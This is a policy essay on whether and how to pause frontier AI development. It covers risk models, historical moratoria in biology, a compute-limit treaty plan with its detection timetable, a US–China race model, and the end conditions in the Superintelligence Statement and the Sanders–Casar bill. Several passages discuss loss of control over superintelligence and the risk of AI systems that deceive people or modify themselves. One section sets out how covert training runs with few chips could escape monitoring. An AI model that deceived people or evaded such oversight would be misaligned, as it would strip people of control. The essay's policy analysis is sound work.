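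The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the year of permissible delay are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not forecasts. Gan derived the central estimate of research productivity from the group's view that requiring safety cases would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent, assuming that this would take a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured that productivity. The promises require the same productivity when the starting risk is lower, such as 5 or 10 percent, only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

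### When waiting adds to the danger

Gan's model includes another harm from delay that Bostrom's simple calculations leave out. Some of the danger comes from training a stronger AI system, and some from running the systems that already exist. Slowing down doesn't reduce the first danger, and it prolongs the second. In the model, a rule that slowed development by limiting computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing.

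For the same reason, Gan's results favour an early pause. On the central estimate, a year-long pause at the beginning would cut the risk from 75 to 15 percent if the company moved the computing power from capability research to safety during the pause and then followed its original development path. A later pause helps less because the models already running are more dangerous and there is less development left to protect. After about month 16 of the 18, a pause with only the usual amount of safety research would increase the risk.

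This seems to contradict Bostrom, who would pause late, but he and Gan assume different things. Bostrom expects research on the finished system to be far more productive, and he imagines pausing before people use it widely. Gan tested a version of the first assumption by supposing that, as models improved, research would become three times as productive and half of what researchers had learned early on would become useless. The best time to start the pause moved to month 9, but that still left a risk of 27 percent, only slightly better than the 30 percent left by pausing at once. If these assumptions are roughly right, pausing early gives up little safety even when a later pause would be better, while pausing too late may do harm.

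Other economists have asked how a rule should change as people learn about the danger. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman concluded in 2024 that a society that can learn about a new technology's risks should usually adopt it slowly at first and then faster. They also found that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power. Koh and Sanguanmoo, in work from 2026 that Gan cites, considered a regulator who does not know how evidence about the danger will arrive. They found that a speed limit that adapts to the evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee.

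## Do restrictions drive development underground or abroad?

Gan's calculations assume that companies obey the rule. Opponents of restrictions often predict that forbidden work will instead continue in secret, move to another country, or pass to people who care less about safety. Each of these three predictions can come true without making the restriction a mistake.

Suppose a ban cuts a dangerous activity to a tenth of its former size, and the remaining tenth goes underground. The ban has made things worse only if hidden projects are more than ten times as dangerous as open ones. Hidden work is often more dangerous, because nobody inspects it and the people involved have a reason to cover up accidents. But it is also usually slower, because those people cannot advertise for staff or buy equipment openly.

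Work that moves abroad may continue at the same scale. The restriction then backfires if the new country has laxer rules and the harm can travel back. An engineered virus, for example, could spread from anywhere, whereas a polluting factory takes most of its pollution with it when it moves.

If a restriction stops careful developers but not reckless ones, the average standard of care falls, but the total danger can still fall because fewer people are doing the work. The restriction is worse than none only if the careful developers were making everyone safer by taking part, for example by finishing first or by setting standards that others copied.

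The tenfold calculation fails when a single success is enough to cause the harm. If one superintelligence could kill everyone, a small hidden project that succeeds is as bad as a large open one. A restriction then helps only if it stops every project or delays the first success long enough for people to use the extra time.

### Secret laboratories

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest historical case for the view that restrictions drive development underground. The Soviet government signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its work on them through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, estimated that the programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least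 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after another senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

The Soviet government therefore hid an enormous project for well over a decade. But the treaty did not drive the project underground, because the Soviet military had worked on germ weapons in secret since the 1920s. The treaty may have made the weapons more attractive by removing rivals, although the United States had already given up its own offensive programme in 1969. The treaty's lack of inspectors is the more useful lesson. The 1993 convention on chemical weapons has inspectors, and its members have declared 97 production plants, but Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

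In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had secretly edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born the next year. Chinese guidelines had forbidden pregnancies from gene-edited embryos since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. Official investigators found that He had forged an ethics approval. Several American scientists had known of his plans and did not stop him. The editing also failed to give either twin the exact natural mutation he was trying to copy.

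He Jiankui recklessly edited human embryos in secret while more careful scientists held back. But only three children were involved. Many fertility clinics could have learned to edit embryos, and some would probably have sold the service if it had been legal. A court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years, China made the practice a crime in 2021, and some prominent scientists called for a worldwide moratorium.

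In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos. Gaps in these prohibitions attract companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up with $30 million, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

### Stem cells at home and abroad

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated from citation records that American research in the field fell 35 to 40 percent below the level expected without the limit. Most of the shortfall came before 2004. After that, researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners closed much of the gap. In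 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research.

Some stem cell research did leave the United States. Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick found that American groups produced about a third of the field's papers in 2002 but only a quarter in 2004, though foreign teams' output might have grown anyway. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell biologist, left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, in 2001. In Britain, a national regulator must license every research project on human embryos, so research that leaves a country does not always move to one with weaker oversight.

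Clinics that sell unproven stem cell treatments are careless, and some patients travel far to reach them. One American had injections in China, Argentina and Mexico after a stroke, and then developed a growth on his spine made of somebody else's cells. But the trade also grew quickly inside the United States, which makes it harder to blame strict medical rules for pushing patients to clinics abroad. Leigh Turner and Paul Knoepfler counted 570 of these clinics in the United States in 2016, and Turner counted 2,754 in 2021, although a more thorough search may explain some of the rise.

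American clinics often argued that a patient's own cells were not a drug, and the FDA mostly did not enforce its rules against them until mid-2021. At one Florida clinic, three women lost most or all of their sight after staff injected their eyes with cells taken from the women's own fat. These clinics are better evidence of the effects of weak enforcement than of strict rules. Few of them used embryonic cells, so the 2001 funding limit does not explain them either.

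### A restriction that held

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then outlawed the cloning of human babies. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, claimed to have produced a cloned baby, but it never offered evidence. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned human exists.

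Besides the laws, the inefficiency of cloning helps explain why there are no known human clones. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts. In 2018, a team in Shanghai announced two healthy monkeys cloned from fetal cells, after placing 79 embryos in 21 females. Anyone who tried this with humans would need many egg donors and surrogate mothers, any of whom might reveal the project. Few people want a cloned child anyway, and infertile couples have better options.

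Restrictions seem to hold best when the work needs scarce resources or many people, and when few people badly want the result. Editing an embryo takes only a small team and ordinary clinic equipment. Training the most advanced AI needs scarce equipment, at least for now, but companies and governments badly want the result.

### What can an AI developer hide?

A large number of chips is the hardest thing to hide. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. China is building its own supply chain, but nobody could build one in secret.

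Ideas are much easier to hide. A better training method may fit in a short document, and someone can copy a finished model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, onto ordinary storage drives. Developers have published the weights of many powerful models, and no government can recall them. Small training runs are also hard to spot, because a few dozen chips fit in an ordinary building.

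These differences shape the most detailed plan for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how many computing operations anyone may use to train a model:

- Training with more than 10^24 operations would be prohibited. This is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the proposed limit.
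- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. In the draft text, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree before it starts.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be housed in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Companies could keep their chips and still run existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

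Inspectors would have to tell training apart from ordinary use. Chips exchange far more data with each other when they train a model than when they run one, so people can still run existing models on chips connected by slow cables but cannot do much training on them. Inspectors could also use cameras and power meters, or rerun a sample of a company's declared work to see whether the results match.

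The limit of 16 chips follows from simple arithmetic. The table uses the plan's own assumptions about how efficiently the chips run:

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When officials should have found them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | First day |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | First day |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Second year |

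The clusters that could break the rule fastest are also the easiest to find, but the timetable for finding smaller ones is optimistic. According to the plan, it is unclear how easily officials could find 1,000 chips, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The plan estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Under the draft text, governments have 120 days to gather every cluster into monitored sites, yet the timetable allows up to two years to find the smallest.

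### What the plan's authors concede

Better algorithms would steadily undermine the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, matching a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21, which sixteen unmonitored chips could do in three days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips, and if it worked, the agreement would fail.

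The plan therefore restricts research as well as chips. It calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but treats it as unavoidable. It argues that enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could use interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers to check what they are doing. The Soviet programme is a warning, since by Alibek's count it employed tens of thousands of people yet stayed largely hidden for years. But Soviet scientists could not easily leave or speak to foreigners, and no treaty gave inspectors the right to visit them.

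Scher and colleagues accept that a government might run a covert project despite their proposed agreement, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI. They also admit that the political will to sign the agreement does not yet exist.

Part of the plan is already out of date. It called for a halt before anyone trained a model that could do much of the work of AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. If he is right, slow cables and limits on training would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to check whether companies were using existing models to find better algorithms.

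### If only the United States stops

A halt in one country is much simpler to arrange, but it may not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. These rough figures are based on the gaps between models in October 2025, and they estimate the time others would need to reach the current frontier, not to build a superintelligence.

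The estimate assumes that Chinese progress is independent of American progress, which the AI Futures Project disputes. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called *distillation*, and they may also steal algorithms and weights. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This is a good reason to think that six months is too low, but the group gives no figure of its own. The effect would also fade as Chinese companies caught up and no longer needed to copy.

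A few months could still be worth having if people used them well. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" of work on alignment, which aims to make models reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the danger. But by these estimates an American pause would gain less time than that, and the United States would no longer be in the lead afterwards.

### When would both countries stop?

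The usual argument is that no country will stop, because each gains by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* tests this with a model of two countries. If a country races and wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it builds. Pausing eliminates that risk but makes the country less likely to win. Winning and keeping control is worth 1, and in the harshest version, losing to a country that keeps control is worth 0. A loss of control harms both countries equally, whichever caused it.

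For two evenly matched countries that have a fairly clear idea of what superintelligence would require, the paper's formulas give these results:

| Cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Both pause if each trusts the other to pause, and otherwise both race |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever each expects of the other |

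The upper limit is so high because a country that pauses alone does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the other country races, it wins about 82 percent of the time, so the overall risk falls only from 15 percent to about 12. The country that pauses gives up most of its chance of winning to reduce the risk by about three percentage points. If the loser still got 30 percent of the benefits, the two limits would drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

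Suppose one country has a clear lead and would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike. The leader would pause even against a racing rival once the harm from a catastrophe reached about 1.4 times the value of winning. The country behind would keep racing until the harm reached about 3.6 times that value, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Above that level, both would pause without having to trust each other, whereas two equal countries would still need trust until the harm reached 8.9 times the value of winning.

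Anyone who thinks human extinction is more than nine times as bad as losing a technological race should conclude that both countries would be better off pausing. But governments act on their own view of the danger. The paper argues that concern is rising, citing expert statements, American opinion polls and international summits, but this evidence reveals little about how seriously China's leaders take the risk. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a prohibition.

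A bigger problem is that a "pause" in the model is more like slow, careful development than a halt, because when both countries pause, one still wins and ends up with a safe superintelligence. The model also assumes that a pause removes all of the risk, and it leaves out verification. Verification is the most important factor in the middle row of the table, because each country will stop only if it believes that the other has stopped.

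### A surveillance state?

Verification also worries many opponents. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports an exchange at a New York Times conference that November. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Companies could still sell access to their existing models, and narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would be exempt. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that enforcing the pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

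The concern that enforcement would require spying on the public seems exaggerated for a limit on only the biggest training runs. Those runs happen in a few enormous buildings, and governments already watch some private businesses very closely without spying on the public. The US nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector present.

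The objection gets stronger the longer a halt lasts. If algorithms kept improving, home computers might eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues think monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable, and they doubt it would be possible. They propose stopping research into better algorithms instead, which would require governments to track what thousands of scientists are working on. A state could easily misuse that power. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal authority and shared international control, but a government intent on abuse might ignore them.

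Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than any government has ever had. This danger is serious but does not justify every kind of monitoring. A government could start with the largest data centres, where inspection intrudes least, and require stronger evidence of danger before restricting what scientists may study.

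### If an authoritarian state gets there first

Amodei wants laws to slow American companies down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also thinks a careful company does more good by continuing to develop AI. In his view, Anthropic can show that safer practices are possible, and its competitors then copy them to attract staff and customers. This is a version of the claim that restrictions shift the work to less careful people. Anthropic earns its money from this work, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but does not make it wrong.

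The argument that restrictions drive development abroad is strong against an American pause that China ignores, but much weaker against a joint one. Amodei seems to agree. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reports that in December he put the chance of China joining a global pause at "very low" but added that "we should try". He thought a worldwide slowdown was more realistic, with democracies holding China back through export controls and better security, and China's leaders limiting AI themselves because it threatens the Communist Party's grip on power.

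Export controls give the United States some leverage. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, and that the controls help protect it. The same controls could slow Chinese companies during an American pause, though smuggling and China's own chip industry would weaken the effect. The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, replies to Amodei that a coalition of democracies cannot govern a danger of this size on its own. It wants the United Nations to start developing verification that can work between rivals who don't trust each other. Cold War arms-control treaties are a precedent, since they let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites despite their rivalry.

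In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not automatically bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh these factors.

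Amodei's objection depends heavily on that question. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes little difference which country builds it, and racing only brings the disaster closer, but the difference between a democracy and a dictatorship could be enormous if the builder can control it. A government therefore has to judge how likely it is that a superintelligence built in a hurry would obey anyone, because the lower that chance, the less a country gains by building it first.

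## Can a moratorium have an end condition that could be met?

Rival governments that agree to stop will also want to know when they may start again. The best precedents come from biology, where scientists and officials have called for several halts since the 1970s and each time stated, more or less clearly, what would end the halt.

| Halt | Scope | End condition | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
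| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to contain them | Leading biologists, then the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Most work resumed in 1975, and official US guidelines followed in 1976 |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | New US grants for making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | A new government policy | The White House and the health department | Lifted in December 2017 |
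| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | Federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research | A new policy, due in 120 days | The White House | Officials missed the deadline |
| Genetically modified crops in the EU, 1998 | All new approvals | Rules on labelling and tracing | A group of national governments | Approvals resumed in May 2004 |
| Heritable genome editing, 2019 | Pregnancies from gene-edited embryos | About five years, then conditions for each country | Scientists proposed it to governments | No worldwide moratorium, though many countries prohibit the practice |
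| Mirror life, 2024 | Creating mirror-image organisms | Compelling evidence that they would not be extremely dangerous | Scientists proposed it to researchers and funders | Nobody has made one |

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones.

These halts used four kinds of end condition: a date, a set of rules, a measured level of risk and a consensus. Some combined two.

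### A date

A moratorium's end date arrives whether or not anyone has learned anything by then, so it matters a great deal what happens if nobody acts. In December 2015 the US Congress barred the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. The provision lapses with each year's budget unless Congress renews it, which it has done year after year, usually with little debate.

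President Trump's May 2025 order on gain-of-function research had the opposite default. It suspended the research until officials wrote a new policy, and gave them 120 days to do so. The deadline passed that September without a policy, and the suspension continued. The default works like a burden of proof, because if officials do nothing, a halt continues unless it needs renewing.

A moratorium's end date can also arrive before the safety problem is solved. In 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 colleagues proposed that no country allow gene-edited pregnancies for perhaps five years. By 2024 researchers still could not reliably avoid unintended changes to an embryo's DNA. In May 2025 three organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

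### A set of rules

Three of the halts in the table ended, each after new rules were adopted. Recombinant DNA is the most encouraging case. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The halt was to last until scientists understood the hazards better *or* could stop the new molecules from spreading.

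That "or" made the condition much easier to meet. When about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, nobody had measured the hazards, but biologists had a plan for containing them. Laboratories would match their precautions to the estimated danger and use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Most work resumed, but the most worrying experiments stayed off limits. Evidence about the hazards came later, in 1979, when NIH scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH continued to relax its rules.

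The biologists had some advantages that AI developers lack. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and a weakened bacterium is a fairly simple safeguard to test. The biologists also kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

Officials can also write rules without settling how dangerous the work is. The 2014 funding pause followed accidents at federal laboratories and stopped 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted ten of them. Officials had hoped to finish their review in about a year, but it took more than three. The policy that ended the pause required a panel to judge, among other things, whether a project's benefits justified its risks, but it set no acceptable level of risk. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years. Adopting the policy met the government's condition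 for ending the pause, whether or not the research had become safer.

In Europe, new rules on genetically modified crops did not satisfy the governments that had demanded them. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals of these crops until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them. The EU passed those rules in 2003. National governments still could not agree on the next application, for a type of sweetcorn, so the European Commission approved it on its own authority in May 2004. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban growing genetically modified crops in their territory, and more than half have done so.

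The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the WTO. In 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" in its approvals between 1999 and 2003, and rejected the wait for new legislation as an excuse. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe. Under these trade rules, a country that halts approvals therefore needs an end condition it can meet reasonably soon.

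A condition that depends on an official body can also be impossible to meet because the body does not exist. From 1975 the US government could not fund research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) unless an ethics board had reviewed it. The board concluded in 1979 that such research could be acceptable, but the government let the board lapse in 1980 and never replaced it. Nobody could then approve a project, and the halt lasted until Congress dropped the requirement in 1993.

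### A measured level of risk

A limit on risk addresses the danger directly, but people have to agree on how to measure the risk. During the dispute over gain-of-function research on flu viruses, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing this work had between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who did this kind of research, put it at less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. If the end condition had been a yearly risk below one in a million, the research would have met it easily by Fouchier's estimate but not by Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

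Agreement on the science may not be enough to end a moratorium either. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catches at zero, and to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists then developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could safely catch, and the commission accepted it in 1994. The moratorium is still in force. The commission's members never agreed on how to inspect whaling ships, and many had come to oppose whaling altogether. Conservationists can reasonably call this a success, but a company asked to stop "until the risk is low" might see it as a warning that the pause may continue even after the risk is low.

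With mirror life, the evidence is hard to get at all. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells, warned that immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria and that natural predators might not eat them. They recommended that nobody make such organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The most direct test would be to build one, and Ball makes a similar objection to a superintelligence ban. Researchers can still study how immune cells react to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce. Such experiments might confirm the danger but could hardly rule out every way it might arise, so the condition may never be met. The scientists could accept that because most expected medical uses need only mirror molecules, which they want to keep legal.

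### A consensus

In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad societal consensus that the particular use was appropriate. After He Jiankui announced the first such babies at the next summit, in 2018, the organisers called instead for a careful path towards clinical trials, and critics complained that they had dropped the demand for consensus.

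Lander and colleagues restored the consensus requirement in their 2019 proposal, with each country judging its own consensus. They explained that this meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority, which rules out the two definitions that are easy to check. A government that wants to proceed can therefore claim that a consensus exists, and its opponents can deny it.

### Six months in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked them to use that time to write shared safety rules that would make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, started an AI company that year.

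In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that he declined to sign the letter but was glad it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad. Opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about future AI, as if all such people had wanted that particular pause. Because the letter tied its demand to GPT-4, it also became easier to dismiss once people were using stronger models every day.

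### The Statement on Superintelligence

The same institute proposed a different condition in October 2025. Its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which Tegmark and Ball debated, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last at least until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in". More than 32,000 people had signed by the time Mowshowitz, himself a signer, wrote about it. Chase Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists supporters as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

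The wording requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will be* built safely, which is a forecast about what developers will do as well as a judgement about the technology. A safe method would not be enough if some companies were likely to ignore it. Because the prohibition is "not lifted before" the conditions hold, governments could also keep it after both had been met.

The signers also understand the condition differently. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, wants scientists to learn how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is close to a zero-risk standard. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would "by definition" be a power people could not control, so no consensus on safety could ever be justified. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement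 for adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz would accept a risk that is very low but "not zero".

Ball called the statement counterproductive. He wrote that he would have stayed silent if it had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He worried about "the 'until proven safe' issue" because he did not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. He also thought any practical version would need a global body strong enough to stop everyone, and that such a body would itself be dangerous.

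Ball's preference for a plain "never" surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project. He had assumed that the drafters added the end condition as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball. But Ball's preference makes some sense, because a plain "never" can remain an expression of values, while "until it is safe" gives governments a reason to set up an authority that decides who may do the research and what counts as safe.

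Some of Ball's critics thought he was asking too much of a single sentence. The writer Scott Alexander defended vague statements as a way for people to show one another that they share a concern, so that they can then work out a plan. Tegmark pointed out that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement. That seems right, because a factory inspector can see a child working at a machine, but nobody yet has a dependable way to tell whether a superintelligence would be safe.

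Another critic argued that developers can prove safety before they build, but Mowshowitz, who is on the same side of the debate, does not think anyone can ever prove that a superintelligence is safe. He thinks people should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most things, since never building it would also have large downsides. This standard fits the statement better than Ball's paraphrase does, because the statement does not mention proof. It requires a consensus among scientists, who agree on many things they cannot prove.

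A government could make that consensus checkable, for example by regularly asking a fixed panel of scientists for their estimates and lifting the prohibition once nine in ten put the risk of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000. Current estimates are far from that threshold. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5 percent. The outcome would also depend heavily on who was on the panel, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that want to build it, while others have devoted their careers to warning about it.

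The second condition, public buy-in, is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Hardin reports that in a national US poll, 64 percent of people thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that, since someone can want regulation and still want the US to build superintelligence first. It also covered only Americans, although the risk would fall on everyone.

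A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's article asked whether any technology had ever met both criteria. IVF suggests that public approval may come only after a technology has been tried. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that conceiving babies in a laboratory was against God's will. In 1978, soon after the first such baby was born healthy, most respondents to a Gallup poll approved of the procedure. People can't safely wait for a first attempt at superintelligence before making up their minds if that attempt might be fatal.

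Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that the statement would hardly affect AI companies for a few years, because it covers only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, and its opponents thought superintelligence was still far off. The statement, read the same way, would have restricted much more work by September 2026, when Amodei warned that AI was increasingly building its own successors.

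### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban, a moratorium and a licence. Under the bill, nobody could build or deploy superintelligence in the United States. Work on other advanced AI would stop at once and could resume after a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

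The moratorium covers systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, the same threshold as in the EU AI Act. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) says the pause would end when the new department "is fully staffed and has set clear rules". Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

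A government could meet this end condition, but it depends on the government's own progress rather than on the danger. A president who opposed the law could end the pause quickly by approving weak rules. A president or Congress that neglected the department could prolong the pause for years, as happened with the IVF ethics board. "Fully staffed" is an especially odd test, since few large agencies ever fill every post. Weak rules seem the more likely outcome under Trump, who told the UN that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

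The standard for approval matters even more, because it would still apply after the pause. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the proposal, Sanders and Casar say the regulator would establish "clear rules and model review processes" to ensure that AI is safe. Roll Call reports that the department would write the rules with advice from a scientific board, but mentions no level of risk at which the department would have to approve or refuse a system. If "ensure" meant a guarantee, no company could get approval. An American court would probably not read it that way, because the Supreme Court said in the benzene case that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". The department could then choose a standard like the EPA's "reasonable certainty of no harm" and define it numerically, or it could accept whatever companies call safe.

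The permanent ban has a different problem, which is how broadly it defines superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence concerns only AI well ahead of all humans at almost everything, but the sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and even systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan reports that the bill's text is narrower and requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Either definition might soon cover ordinary commercial models, if it doesn't already.

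A second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. This difference matters because Anthropic already treats some of its models as if they could significantly help with biological weapons. If such abilities trigger a permanent ban, the approval process would never apply to those models, even if their safety case improved.

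Casar defended the bill by saying that companies in other industries do not get to set rules according to their own tolerance for risk. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Others objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause does not depend on reaching one.

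Sanders had used a similar end condition that March in a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the moratorium would last "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public" from AI's dangers. Gizmodo reported that the legislation would have to require government approval of AI systems before release and ensure that data centres do not raise electricity prices or worsen climate change. Taken literally, the climate requirement is a zero-risk standard that hardly any large new user of electricity could meet.

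### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei rejects a pause, but his essay of November 2026 proposes rules that would stop particular work until something has happened. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

| Principle | What companies or governments must do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company assesses a new frontier model each time it starts training it or using it internally |
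| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the model, and the government can block it if the risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly the access of employees check that the safeguards work as described |
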